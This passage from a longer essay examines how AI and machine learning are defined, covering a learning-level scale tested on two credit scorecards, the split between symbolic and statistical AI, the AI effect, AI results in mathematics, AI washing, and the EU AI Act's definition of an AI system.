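The nearest-neighbour method also fits poorly into this ranking. It classifies a new case by finding the most similar stored cases and taking a vote among their labels. It need not fit any weights, so its "training" can consist of saving the data, much as Samuel's rote learning did, yet it ranks two levels above logistic regression. Poretschkin and Naeven describe each level as extending the one before, but a method that stores cases does not extend one that fits weights. The levels are better read as different kinds of influence than as amounts of learning.

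Neural networks cause a similar problem. The scale puts deep networks at level 4 because their inner units act as learned features, even though people choose the layout and the data determine only the numbers in it, which would suggest level 1. By that reasoning, the single logistic unit is at level 1 and the three-unit network for foreign payments, if trained, is at level 4, so adding two units skips levels 2 and 3. The paper mentions a more gradual measure, the VC dimension, which expresses the size of a hypothesis space as a number, but does not use it because it can be complicated to calculate.

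### Two scorecards from the same records

To test the scale, Poretschkin and Naeven built two credit scorecards from the same public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. A scorecard is a table that gives a customer points for each feature, and the total determines the credit score. They removed age and number of dependants for ethical reasons and kept 30% of the records for testing.

Both scorecards divide each feature into bands. Each band gets a "weight of evidence", which is the logarithm of the ratio of the share of all good customers in that band to the share of all defaulters in it. In one early division of monthly income, the band of 9,900 and above held 13.7% of the good customers and 8.7% of the defaulters, so its weight of evidence was ln(13.7/8.7), or 0.45. Logistic regression then finds a weight for each feature, and the results are converted into points so that every 20 extra points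 double the odds that the customer will not default.

The scorecards differ in how the bands and features were chosen. For the first, a decision-tree program picked the band edges that best separated defaulters from other customers. Another procedure then added features one at a time, as long as each improved the model's average precision by at least 0.002. For the second, the researchers looked at tables of default rates, adjusted the bands by hand, and kept the features whose score for predictive value was at least 0.02.

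| | Automatic bands and features | Manual bands and features |
|---|---|---|
| Bands for monthly income | Nine, with edges such as 3,332.5 | Six, with edges such as 3,000 |
| Points for no, one, or more late payments of 30–59 days | 8, −13, −28 | 8, −14, −29 |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUROC) | 0.8517 | 0.8502 |
| Average precision | 0.3737 | 0.3602 |
| Level | 3a | 1 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a riskier score than a randomly chosen customer who did not default. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1. Among 10,000 such pairs of customers, the automatic scorecard would correctly order about 15 more than the manual one.

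Average precision depends mostly on the customers whom the model ranks as riskiest. Suppose a model ranks ten customers by risk, and the two who default are in second and fourth place. Average precision is the mean, taken at each defaulter, of the share of customers up to that point who defaulted. Here the shares are one in two and two in four, so the average precision is 0.5. The AUROC for the same ranking is 0.81, because the defaulters outrank the others in 13 of 16 pairs. Average precision is the harsher measure when defaults are rare. In the credit data only about 7% of customers defaulted, so guessing would score about 0.07, and both scorecards do far better than that.

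The two scorecards share five of their six features and use identical bands for late payments, but they can still score the same person differently. Someone using 12% of their credit limit gets 23 points for it from the automatic scorecard and 16 from the manual one, which changes the estimated odds by about 27%. Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

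### What sets the level of the whole

The two scorecards have the same form and almost the same accuracy, but they are two levels apart on the scale. The scale measures how a scorecard was made, so nobody could work out its level from the finished table of points. That is defensible, because whether something was learned depends on its history, as with the soybean rules. But being wrongly refused a loan harms a customer just as much when the scorecard's bands were drawn by hand.

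The manual scorecard's place at level 1 is also doubtful. The researchers looked at default rates while drawing its bands, and aimed for the highest predictive value. They kept features by a numerical cut-off that a few lines of code could have applied. If a program had applied it, the step would count as selection, level 2. The data influenced the scorecard in much the same way, but through a person's decisions. Similarly, Hoadley described engineers at Fair, Isaac in the 1960s and 1970s dividing up customers with a "manual" algorithm, similar in concept to a decision-tree program. If having a person follow an algorithm by hand can lower the level, a company could lower its system's level by having an employee redraw the bands. Poretschkin and Naeven accept that setting new bands by hand destroys the capability to infer, though merely merging similar ones does not. In their example, doing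 everything by hand lowered AUROC by 0.0015.

The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is also less firm than the gap between the scorecards suggests. A footnote in the paper gives the example of a feature that runs from 0 to 100 and can be split only at whole numbers. One split allows 99 possibilities and two allow 4,851, so the program is choosing from a list, which is level 2. With many splits, the list becomes too long to search, and the program effectively constructs the bands. Late payments come in small whole numbers, so the automatic scorecard had only a short list to choose from for that feature.

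The automatic scorecard got level 3a because the component with the highest level sets the level of the whole workflow, a rule that the paper says it introduced "tacitly". The last layer of many deep networks is a logistic regression or a multiclass version of it. The rule is useful because it stops a supplier from pointing only to that layer and calling an image classifier a level 1 system.

But the rule doesn't account for how much a component matters. Suppose the researchers had drawn every band by hand except those for debt ratio, a minor feature worth between −5 and 8 points, and left those to the decision tree. The scorecard would be at level 3a. If they had drawn those bands by hand too, it would drop to level 1, though its scores would hardly change. A better practice would be to give the level of each component and test how much the scores change when a fixed, hand-made substitute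 replaces it. The two scorecards come close to such a test for the bands and features together, and the substitution made very little difference to accuracy. Replacing the inner layers of an image classifier with hand-made features would probably make a large difference.

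## How symbolic AI and statistical learning came to be seen as opposites

Samuel's checkers player, SpamAssassin and Stockfish all combine hand-written rules with numbers fitted to data. But people often describe symbolic AI and statistical learning as rival schools and expect a system to belong to one of them. This expectation comes more from the history of the research groups than from how the programs work. Over the decades, the groups changed what they meant by "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", and whom they counted as working on either.

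### Perceptrons and reasoning programs

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a simplified nerve cell that adds up weighted inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold. Between 1957 and 1961 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt turned this idea into the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify images by adjusting its weights. According to *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), the hardware version had 400 light sensors and used electric motors to change its weights.

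John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" for a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College. He later said he chose it partly to escape the association with cybernetics, Wiener's study of machines that correct themselves through feedback. McCarthy and his colleagues wanted programs that reason with symbols.

But the groups had not yet separated. They met at large conferences in the early 1960s, and Marvin Minsky, a leader of the symbolic group, had built a neural network machine as a student in 1951. Cardon and colleagues themselves list Samuel's checkers among the "toy" worlds of symbolic AI, although his program learned its weights from play. They seem to have classified his work more by the people he associated with than by his method.

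Funding then widened the gap. Between 1964 and 1974 a small group at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the money that the US Air Force and the defence research agency ARPA gave to AI. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved that a perceptron with one layer of weights cannot detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. A single logistic regression fails on the foreign card and foreign address example for the same reason. More layers solve the problem, but researchers did not yet have a good way to train them, and most funding for neural networks ended.

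The theorem is about what one weighted sum can express. It is not evidence that symbols are better than numbers, but many people have remembered the episode that way. Glass Bead's *Machines that Morph Logic* notes that the clash between Minsky and Rosenblatt is often simplified into a dispute between rules and networks. Langley (1986) recalled in *On Machine Learning* that research on learning went with pattern recognition as AI and pattern recognition became separate fields.

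### When machine learning was mostly symbolic

Learning returned to AI in symbolic form. In 1970 Patrick Winston, a student of Minsky's, presented a program that learned descriptions of simple structures from line drawings. *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the example of an arch, which the program could describe as two rectangles that do not touch but together support a roof of any shape. Winston trained it with drawings of arches and non-arches.

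In 1980 Mitchell and two colleagues organised the first machine learning workshop. Dietterich, one of about thirty people who came, remembers "probably thirty completely different talks". In an interview for Mitchell's podcast, he said that researchers then believed each learning problem had one right answer, usually a particular logical expression. If a program found another expression that fitted the examples equally well, they thought the program had gone wrong. They had no settled practice of testing programs on examples they had not been trained on.

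These researchers popularised the name "machine learning" and, according to *Statistics at a Crossroads; Who is for the Challenge?*, identified themselves as AI researchers. In the first issue of the journal *Machine Learning*, Langley wrote that the field shared AI's "bias towards symbolic representations rather than numeric ones", though it did not exclude numbers. Neural network researchers formed a separate community. The Scientist's *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child* treats "neural networks" and "AI" as competitors and reports that Papert conceded that networks had supplanted AI.

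*A Summary of Machine Learning Papers From IJCAI-85*, by Dietterich, Flann and Wilkins, covers the 31 learning papers at the main international AI conference of 1985. The table lists some of its categories, which show how broadly people used the word "learning".

| Kind of work | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people to design a knowledge-based system | 3 | MORE interviews an expert about faults, symptoms and tests, using eight strategies for drawing out answers |
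| Learning apprentices | 2 | LEAP watches an expert design a circuit and turns unfamiliar steps into general rules |
| Saving useful sequences of steps | 2 | A robot planner stores a sequence once it has used it twice |
| Explanation-based learning | 6 | A program reads a story about a kidnapping and builds a general plan from what it knows about theft and bargaining |
| Control systems and genetic algorithms | 3 | A program learns to balance a pole on a moving cart by adjusting weights whenever the pole falls |
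| Practical algorithms for learning a concept from examples | 1 | A relative of ID3 prefers decision trees that people can follow |

Only one practical algorithm sorted examples into classes, now the textbook case of machine learning. Dietterich and colleagues described one of the systems for gathering expert knowledge as "basically a menu-based editor". The eight papers on saved sequences and explanations were mainly about programs that could already have worked out the answers they reached, so by Dietterich's later test most of their gains were in speed.

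As late as 1991, Kocabas's survey *A review of learning* traced the field's history from neural networks to symbolic concepts and then to systems that start with a great deal of knowledge, though it mentioned that interest in neural networks was reviving.

### Shared datasets and held-out examples

Langley (1997) wrote in *Machine Learning for Intelligent Systems* that in 1986 most machine learning researchers accepted only certain methods as part of their field, mainly those that learned logical rules or decision trees. By 1996 they accepted any method that improved with experience, and also studied neural networks, methods that store cases, and methods that learn probabilities. But they worked on a narrower range of tasks, and many had moved from language, planning and perception to simple classification.

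One cause was the supply of data. David Aha, then a graduate student, set up an archive at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), from which anyone could download datasets, including the soybean cases. It was new for many researchers to reuse the same datasets as benchmarks, although *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that splitting data into training and test sets was already an old practice.

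The other cause was a change in what counted as success. Valiant's theory allowed a learner to be slightly wrong, and Dietterich dates statistical machine learning from the paper that introduced it. Dietterich also compared decision trees with a neural network at pronouncing English text and found the network slightly better, which made him see that the two communities were working on the same problem. Researchers at Irvine, particularly Langley, pressed for separate test sets.

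Together these practices removed the reason for preferring symbolic methods. Suppose a file lists 500 plants with their diseases, and a researcher hides the diseases of 150 of them. A decision tree, a neural network and a logistic regression can each predict the hidden diseases, and the method with the fewest mistakes is judged best, even if another method gives more readable rules. A program that interviews an expert has no hidden answers to predict, and one that saves sequences of steps can be measured by time saved but not by fewer errors. The 13 papers in the top four rows of the table fit this kind of comparison poorly. Judging methods by their errors on hidden data therefore brought statistical methods into machine learning and pushed much of its earlier work out.

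*Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) found that 37% of the papers surveyed from a leading 2011 conference used data from the UCI archive, and 23% used only UCI or artificial data. It cites Langley's *The changing science of machine learning* (2011) for the point that the archive had drawn too much effort towards classification and regression (predicting a number) at the expense of other problems.

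Commercial pressures also contributed to the split, though their effect is harder to measure. The market for expert systems collapsed after the mid-1980s, partly because customers also had to buy expensive specialized workstations. Langley adds that companies interested in data mining, the search for useful patterns in large databases, rewarded work on classification.

Neural networks did not benefit straight away. The dispute was now between two kinds of statistical learning, and in the 1990s many researchers preferred support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin. Fitting one is a convex problem, so the procedure cannot get stuck at a solution that is worse than the best one. Neural networks lack this guarantee, and researchers told Cardon and colleagues that conferences refused papers about them for years.

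In 2012 a neural network won an image recognition contest by about ten percentage points, using 1.2 million labelled images. Most people then came to use "AI" to mean neural networks, though McCarthy had chosen the term to distance himself from Wiener. Cardon and colleagues quote the statistician Michael Jordan's remark that Wiener's programme now dominates "under the banner of McCarthy's terminology".

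### Measuring the division with citations

Cardon and colleagues also tried to measure the division. In February 2018 they found 27,656 publications that mentioned "artificial intelligence" in Web of Science, an index of scientific publications. They took the 100 authors these publications cited most and linked those who were regularly cited together. A program that detects communities split the network into two groups, one including McCarthy, Minsky, Simon and Newell, and the other including the neural network researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun.

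One timeline draws on 65,522 publications with symbolic terms such as "expert system", "minimax" and "Prolog", and 106,278 with neural network terms such as "perceptron" and "deep learning". It compares how many publications from each period between 1935 and 2005 the two collections cited. The neural network collection cited more from the early years, the symbolic collection cited more from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and the neural network collection cited more again from the mid-1990s.

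The network of authors is the better evidence because its split came from citations, not from the researchers' own lists of terms. But Breiman, the theorist Vladimir Vapnik and Mitchell are all on the neural network side, although Mitchell became known for a symbolic learning program. That side looks more like a group of people who work on learning than a group who work on neural networks.

The timeline depends heavily on the search terms, which leave out logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines. A paper on AlphaZero that mentioned both "tree search" and "deep neural networks" would be in both collections. The chart also has neural networks leading from the mid-1990s, but in the interviews researchers describe those years as a long winter. The chart probably reflects later citations, including those from the deep learning boom, more than what researchers thought at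 the time.

### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, drew a different line through the same history. His short essay makes an argument with four main premises:

1. Computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so within a little more than the length of a research project, far more of it becomes available.
2. Search and learning go on improving as computing grows.
3. Building in human knowledge of a subject helps at first, but the gains level off, and the added complexity makes it harder to use more computing.
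4. Time that researchers spend on one approach is time they do not spend on the other.

He concludes that researchers should build general methods for discovering knowledge and leave out what people have already discovered. He cites chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where he says methods built on human knowledge lost to methods that used more computing.

Sutton groups search with learning, although search was a central technique of symbolic AI. His division therefore differs from the one between symbolic AI and statistical learning.

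| Part of a program | Symbolic or statistical | Sutton's division |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN's rules | Symbolic | Built-in knowledge |
| Deep Blue's search | Symbolic | General method |
| Hand-drawn bands in a credit scorecard | Statistical | Built-in knowledge |
| AlphaZero's network | Statistical | General method |

His chess example supports his argument less clearly than he suggests. Deep Blue won largely through search, but it also relied on an evaluation function that its team had mostly written by hand.

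The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days that people still build a great deal into learning systems. Image-recognition networks use convolution, which applies the same small detector everywhere in the picture, because a person realised that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears. Sutton mentions convolution but counts it as a minimal assumption. Cardon and colleagues also found that human design had shifted from describing features to choosing a network's layers, connections and objective. Later results partly favour Sutton. In 2020 Google researchers showed that networks without convolution could match or beat those with it on images, provided they trained on enough data. With less data, convolution still helped.

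That result suggests that the argument has a limited scope. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts the lesson for problems that suit search and learning with very large amounts of data. Sutton's examples are of this kind, since a program can generate more data by playing more games of Go. More computing power won't give a bank with 200 past defaults more defaults to learn from, and Harrell's estimates suggest that the bank should assume that effects are additive.

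### Trained models that use exact programs

In a debate with LeCun in 2017 and a paper in 2018, the psychologist Gary Marcus gave another reply, that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic methods. In Cardon and colleagues' summary, he argued that neural networks generalise badly beyond their training examples, need too much labelled data, can't take in existing knowledge or isolate abstract rules, and are hard to explain.

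AlphaGeometry, from Google DeepMind, is close to what he asked for. It combines a language model with a deduction engine that applies hand-written rules of geometry. Suppose it must prove that a triangle *ABC* with *AB* = *AC* has equal angles at *B* and *C*. The engine derives everything it can from the given facts but can't complete the proof. The language model then suggests adding a point *D* halfway between *B* and *C*. The three sides of triangle *ABD* now match the three sides of triangle *ACD*, so the engine can conclude that the angles are equal. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that the second version solved 42 of 50 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

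AlphaProof, which the same company described in *Nature* in November 2025, uses a more general exact program. Its network writes proofs for Lean, a proof checker with a small, hand-written core. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the network might write the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n* and propose *m* + *n* as half the sum. Lean confirms that 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*), however the network found it. In training, the network learned from the proofs that Lean accepted, so a symbolic program supplied the feedback for a statistical one.

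Language models now also use ordinary code in everyday work. The model writes a request, such as a calculation or a command to run a test, in an agreed format. A conventional program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The agents that wrote the Craftax player worked this way. Stockfish reverses the arrangement, with a hand-written search calling a trained network to score positions.

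These systems don't refute Sutton's argument. Lean's rules, like the rules of chess that AlphaZero was given, define what counts as a correct answer without suggesting how to find one. AlphaGeometry's engine is closer to what he warned against, because people built methods for solving one kind of problem into it. In July 2025, a version of Google's Gemini solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems, including the geometry problem, by writing proofs in ordinary language without a geometry engine. Human graders checked the proofs, as Lean does for AlphaProof.

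## Why solved problems stop being called AI

The AI effect is the tendency, among researchers and others, to stop calling an ability intelligent, or the method behind it AI, once machines have mastered that ability. It most affects search and hand-written rules, because the tasks that made them famous, such as checkers and chess, were among the first that computers did well.

### Three claims in one slogan

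In *Machines Who Think*, a history of the field, Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics said it wasn't thinking. She also described the "odd paradox" that programs that worked were absorbed into the fields that used them, which left AI researchers with only the unsolved problems.

The best-known version is Tesler's Theorem, as Douglas Hofstadter printed it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979): "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." In his *CV*, the computer scientist Larry Tesler dates his remark to about 1970 and words it differently: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else. Rodney Brooks told *Wired* in 2002 that whenever researchers figure out a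 piece of intelligence, it stops being magical and people call it just a computation.

These remarks mix claims that need separate evidence. Hofstadter's wording suggests that people stop using the word "AI" for a product or method they once called AI. Tesler's own wording suggests that the standard for intelligence changes, so an ability that once seemed to prove it no longer does. People who complain about the AI effect usually add that the change is unfair, because its only purpose is to avoid calling machines intelligent. But people can drop a label for reasons unrelated to intelligence, and they can revise a standard for good reasons.

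### Road maps and bank cheques

Route planning has largely lost the AI label, but hardly because people raised their standard for intelligence, since few ever took skill with a road map as proof of it. In 1968 Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael of the Stanford Research Institute published A*, a search method that came out of work on a mobile robot called Shakey. For each partial route, A* adds the distance covered so far to an estimate of the distance left, such as the straight line to the goal, and extends the route with the lowest total. A route that has covered 4 km and has 3 km left in a straight line scores 7, so A* extends it before one that has covered 2 km and has 6 km left. Students still learn A* in AI courses, but few drivers would call their satnav's route-finding AI. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act even treat a method's long use as a sign that it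 is not AI.

Character recognition shows that the AI label doesn't depend on the method either. In 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues described a system that used trained neural networks to read several million bank cheques a day. A much larger network of the same kind won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Yet a customer who photographs a cheque today probably thinks of the reading as a feature of the bank's app, not as AI.

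After the market for expert systems collapsed, many researchers used other names for their work because "AI" had become associated with broken promises.

### Deep Blue and the meaning of chess

Chess is a harder case because people had publicly treated it as a test of intelligence. In 1958 Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. In the book that made Tesler's Theorem famous, Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

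Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions, and it could do nothing except play chess. Critics said that it had won by brute force, without understanding. On its website for the match, IBM wrote that the short answer to whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence was "no." But the team's paper about the machine appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers thus kept classing it as AI after the public and IBM had stopped.

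The standard also changed. In February 1996, after Kasparov had lost one game to an earlier version of Deep Blue, Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He said one could bypass deep thinking in chess, the way one can fly without flapping one's wings.

There is a good argument that Hofstadter was right to change his mind about chess, and that his reversal is not a clear example of the AI effect. In people, strong chess goes with planning, memory and years of study, and before computers nobody knew another way to play well, so observers inferred that the game required a powerful general mind. Deep Blue's win in 1997 refuted that empirical guess. Anyone who still treated championship chess as proof of general intelligence after that would have been ignoring the evidence.

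How strongly a test supports a conclusion depends on how much more likely a pass is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. Suppose an observer in 1990 put the odds that some new machine had general intelligence at 1 to 99, and thought a machine with it was 100 times as likely to win at championship chess as a machine without it. A win would then have raised the odds to 100 to 99, or about even. Once the observer knows that a machine can win by search alone, they might think general intelligence makes a win only twice as likely. The same win then raises the odds to 2 to 99, a probability of about 2%. The estimate is lower because the observer has learned how little the test requires, not because of prejudice against machines. Chess can still be a useful test of people, who can't examine a hundred million positions a second.

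On this view, the history McCorduck described is partly a series of discoveries that particular tasks require less intelligence than people had supposed. People learn this about a task when a program excels at it and fails at everything else.

However, the argument covers only some of the reasons people give. Brooks was describing people who lose respect for an ability because they know how the program does it. If that were a good reason, no machine could count as intelligent, since its engineers can always describe the mechanism at some level, and people wouldn't count either once we had a complete account of the brain. The real evidence against Deep Blue's intelligence was its narrowness, which anyone could have established by testing it on checkers, without knowing how it worked.

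### Telling a correction from moved goalposts

Moving the goalposts means changing a test because someone has passed it. To an observer, this can look the same as correcting a flawed test, because in both cases people call the test poor after a machine passes it.

It helps a great deal if someone set the criterion beforehand and said what passing it would mean. Hofstadter wrote in 1979 that championship chess would take general intelligence, so anyone can see which of his beliefs failed and that he admitted it. A critic who said only after the match that chess had never mattered would have left no earlier prediction to check.

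*Open Problems*, from the research group Epoch AI, applies the idea to mathematics. It is a collection of unsolved problems, each with a computer program that can check a proposed solution, so what counts as success is settled before any AI model tries. Epoch AI sells access to the checking programs, and OpenAI has been the only buyer. OpenAI can therefore test as many attempts as it likes, but because the problems are unsolved, the programs don't contain the answers. Such criteria can still change. On September 16, 2026, Epoch AI changed its policy on problems that people and AI solve together, and published the change with its date so readers can tell which results came before it.

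If nobody wrote down the original criterion, one can ask whether the critic would apply the new one to people. It also helps to ask whether the critic names a fact about the system, such as Deep Blue's narrowness, or only the fact that it is a machine.

### Mathematics in 2026

The hardest test of these questions so far has come from mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), few mathematicians had expected AI models to do as well as they did at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But those results didn't necessarily mean that AI would make important strides in research, because Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, while research mathematics consists of open questions. That distinction was fair, and it made open questions the next test.

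AI models met the standard within about a year. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 problems were completely solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models. The LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four.

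One could play down AI's successes in mathematics by arguing that it is mainly good at finding counterexamples, single cases that refute a general claim. The title of one mathematician's 2026 article, *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, expresses this view. For example, the formula *n*<sup>2</sup> + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number *n* from 0 to 39, and someone might conjecture that it always does, but 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A general proof, by contrast, has to cover infinitely many cases. If AI's successes were mostly counterexamples, one could say, as people did about Deep Blue, that the machine had only searched through more possibilities than a person can.

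The objection that AI mainly finds counterexamples is a factual claim, so djbinder could test it, and found no support for it. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, against a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues give a similar figure for OpenAI's release, in which 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, are counterexamples. The two counts are not independent, since OpenAI's October results fall within the six months djbinder studied. People may also have already found the easier counterexamples, which would lower AI's share.

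Others questioned the originality of the work. One of OpenAI's papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a large region where nobody had been able to rule them out. Leech and colleagues quote one assessment of the proof's originality as "nothing much", and note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. They also quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

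Disqualifying mathematicians for combining known methods would rule out many people. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of short signed responses, Roman Sauer recalls the common wisdom that mathematicians have a few tricks they apply again and again. OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems use one of Sauer's own tricks, and Sauer calls both solutions "deeply creative".

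Other objections concern what the results are worth to people. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a model settled a problem open since 1939, and a picture caption in the article raises the question of how much a solution is worth if you can't understand how the AI found it. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson concedes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but replies that anyone who harps on this misunderstands how mathematics progresses. He also quotes a protest by the Association for Human Mathematics: "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done."

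These objections are not cases of the AI effect, because someone can make all of them and still fully accept that the machines have the ability. They may be sound, and Aaronson himself wants to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics.

The label has hardly changed in mathematics either, and everyone in these arguments calls the theorem-proving systems AI. One reason may be that critics could dismiss Deep Blue because it only played chess, whereas the language models that prove theorems also write code and answer letters. Another may be that mathematicians agreed long ago on what a proof is. For 42% of OpenAI's problems, the release includes a complete proof in Lean, which checks proofs by the same rules whoever wrote them.

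### What people say after reading about AI

*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested experimentally whether news about AI changes people's standards. They listed 20 human attributes, expecting people to see ten as shared with AI, such as using logic, using language and recognising faces, and ten as distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and having relationships. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division. Respondents rated humans above AI on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

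Santoro and Monin then split about 800 people into two groups. One read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. The group that read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher than the group that read about trees. Further studies considered other explanations, including that participants were only giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In one of them, telling people that AI was improving produced the same result. The five studies had 5,111 participants in all. Simmons reports the direction of the change but not its size.

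Santoro and Monin also predicted, as Tesler's remark would suggest, that people would rate the attributes they share with AI as less essential to being human. But people who had read about AI rated logic and language as no less essential than other participants did. Since the question was about being human, the experiments don't show whether anyone stopped regarding logic as a sign of intelligence. They support the weaker claim that people give more weight to whatever still seems out of reach for machines. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin note that the experiments took place before ChatGPT made language models widely known, and ask whether regular users would still react the same way.

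A later study did find that people rate abilities as less essential to humans after reading that machines have them. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, ran three experiments with 920 people recruited online. In one, 80 people read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, meaning the capacity to think and act. Another 80 read that robots, such as robot vacuum cleaners, were still at an early stage, and 80 read nothing. All of them then rated seven abilities, such as planning and communication, on a scale from 1 ("more essential for robots") to 7 ("more essential for humans").

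| What people read | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Robots have high agency | 4.65 |
| Nothing | 5.01 |
| Robots have low agency | 5.20 |

The high-agency group differs from the group that read nothing by 0.46 standard deviations, and from the low-agency group by 0.59. Psychologists usually call differences of about half a standard deviation medium-sized.

The result is hard to interpret, however, because the scale compares humans with robots. Someone who has just read that robots plan well could reasonably move planning towards the robots' end without thinking it any less important for humans. Santoro and Monin avoided this problem by asking only about humans, and they found no drop in ratings. The second experiment by Xu and colleagues gives some support to their explanation. People who had read about highly capable robots agreed much more strongly that the line between humans and machines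 was blurring, and they again rated these abilities as less distinctively human.

### AI washing

While some products lose the label "AI", sellers apply it to others that hardly qualify. This reverse of the AI effect is called AI washing. It means presenting hand-written rules, simple statistics or human labour as AI, usually to attract customers or investors, and it has become more tempting as the label has become more valuable.

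In the most recent US enforcement case, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has sued over a supposed AI platform for trading cryptocurrency, according to Romero's *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (2026). The SEC alleges that two shell companies impersonated financial advisers, drew in more than 300 investors through WhatsApp groups and took $12.5 million, and that the AI trading signals never existed. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026), which seems to be about the same action, puts the losses at more than $15 million.

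An earlier case fits the usual meaning of AI washing better. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. Saniger had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that the app used AI to complete purchases in online shops. According to the prosecutors, workers in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand, and the rate of automation was effectively zero.

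More cases may follow. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) reports that the SEC's head of enforcement, David Woodcock, told Reuters the agency is reviewing what AI companies disclose to investors. SEC lawyers are looking for several kinds of fraud, including a company's failure to disclose its use of AI properly, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*.

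In both cases, the authorities allege a plain falsehood. They say the trading signals didn't exist in one case and people did the work in the other. It would be much harder to prove that a company lied by calling a rule-based system or a logistic regression AI, because researchers counted MYCIN as AI and logistic regression fits Mitchell's definition of learning. A firm that sells either as AI may be trading on the word's prestige without saying anything false.

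## Where the European Union's AI Act draws the line

The EU's AI Act, which came into force on August 1, 2024, bans a few uses of AI and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as scoring people's creditworthiness. A program that does the same job but falls outside the Act's definition of an AI system is not subject to any of these rules.

### From a list of methods to one verb

The European Commission's 2021 proposal defined an AI system as software that used at least one technique listed in Annex I and could generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for goals that people had set. Annex I listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches (including expert systems), and statistical approaches together with search and optimisation. Under this definition, MYCIN, Deep Blue and a bank's logistic regression would all have counted as AI.

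The annex also covered much else, including spreadsheets that fit trend lines, which use a statistical method, and programs that plan delivery rounds, which use optimisation. According to Poretschkin and Naeven, the main objection was that it would cover many conventional programs. Other critics feared that a list would miss methods invented later, and doubted that lawmakers could update it quickly enough. Shortening the list would have reduced the number of conventional programs covered but made the other problems worse.

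The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, removed the annex in a compromise draft. It put the methods into two recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, and named logistic regression there as a machine learning technique. The final Act does not name logistic regression. This omission is weak evidence for a bank that argues lawmakers took it out on purpose, because the final recital names no individual techniques, not even neural networks.

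Article 3(1) of the final Act defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that works with some degree of autonomy and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" for an explicit or implicit objective. These outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, must be able to affect a physical or virtual environment.

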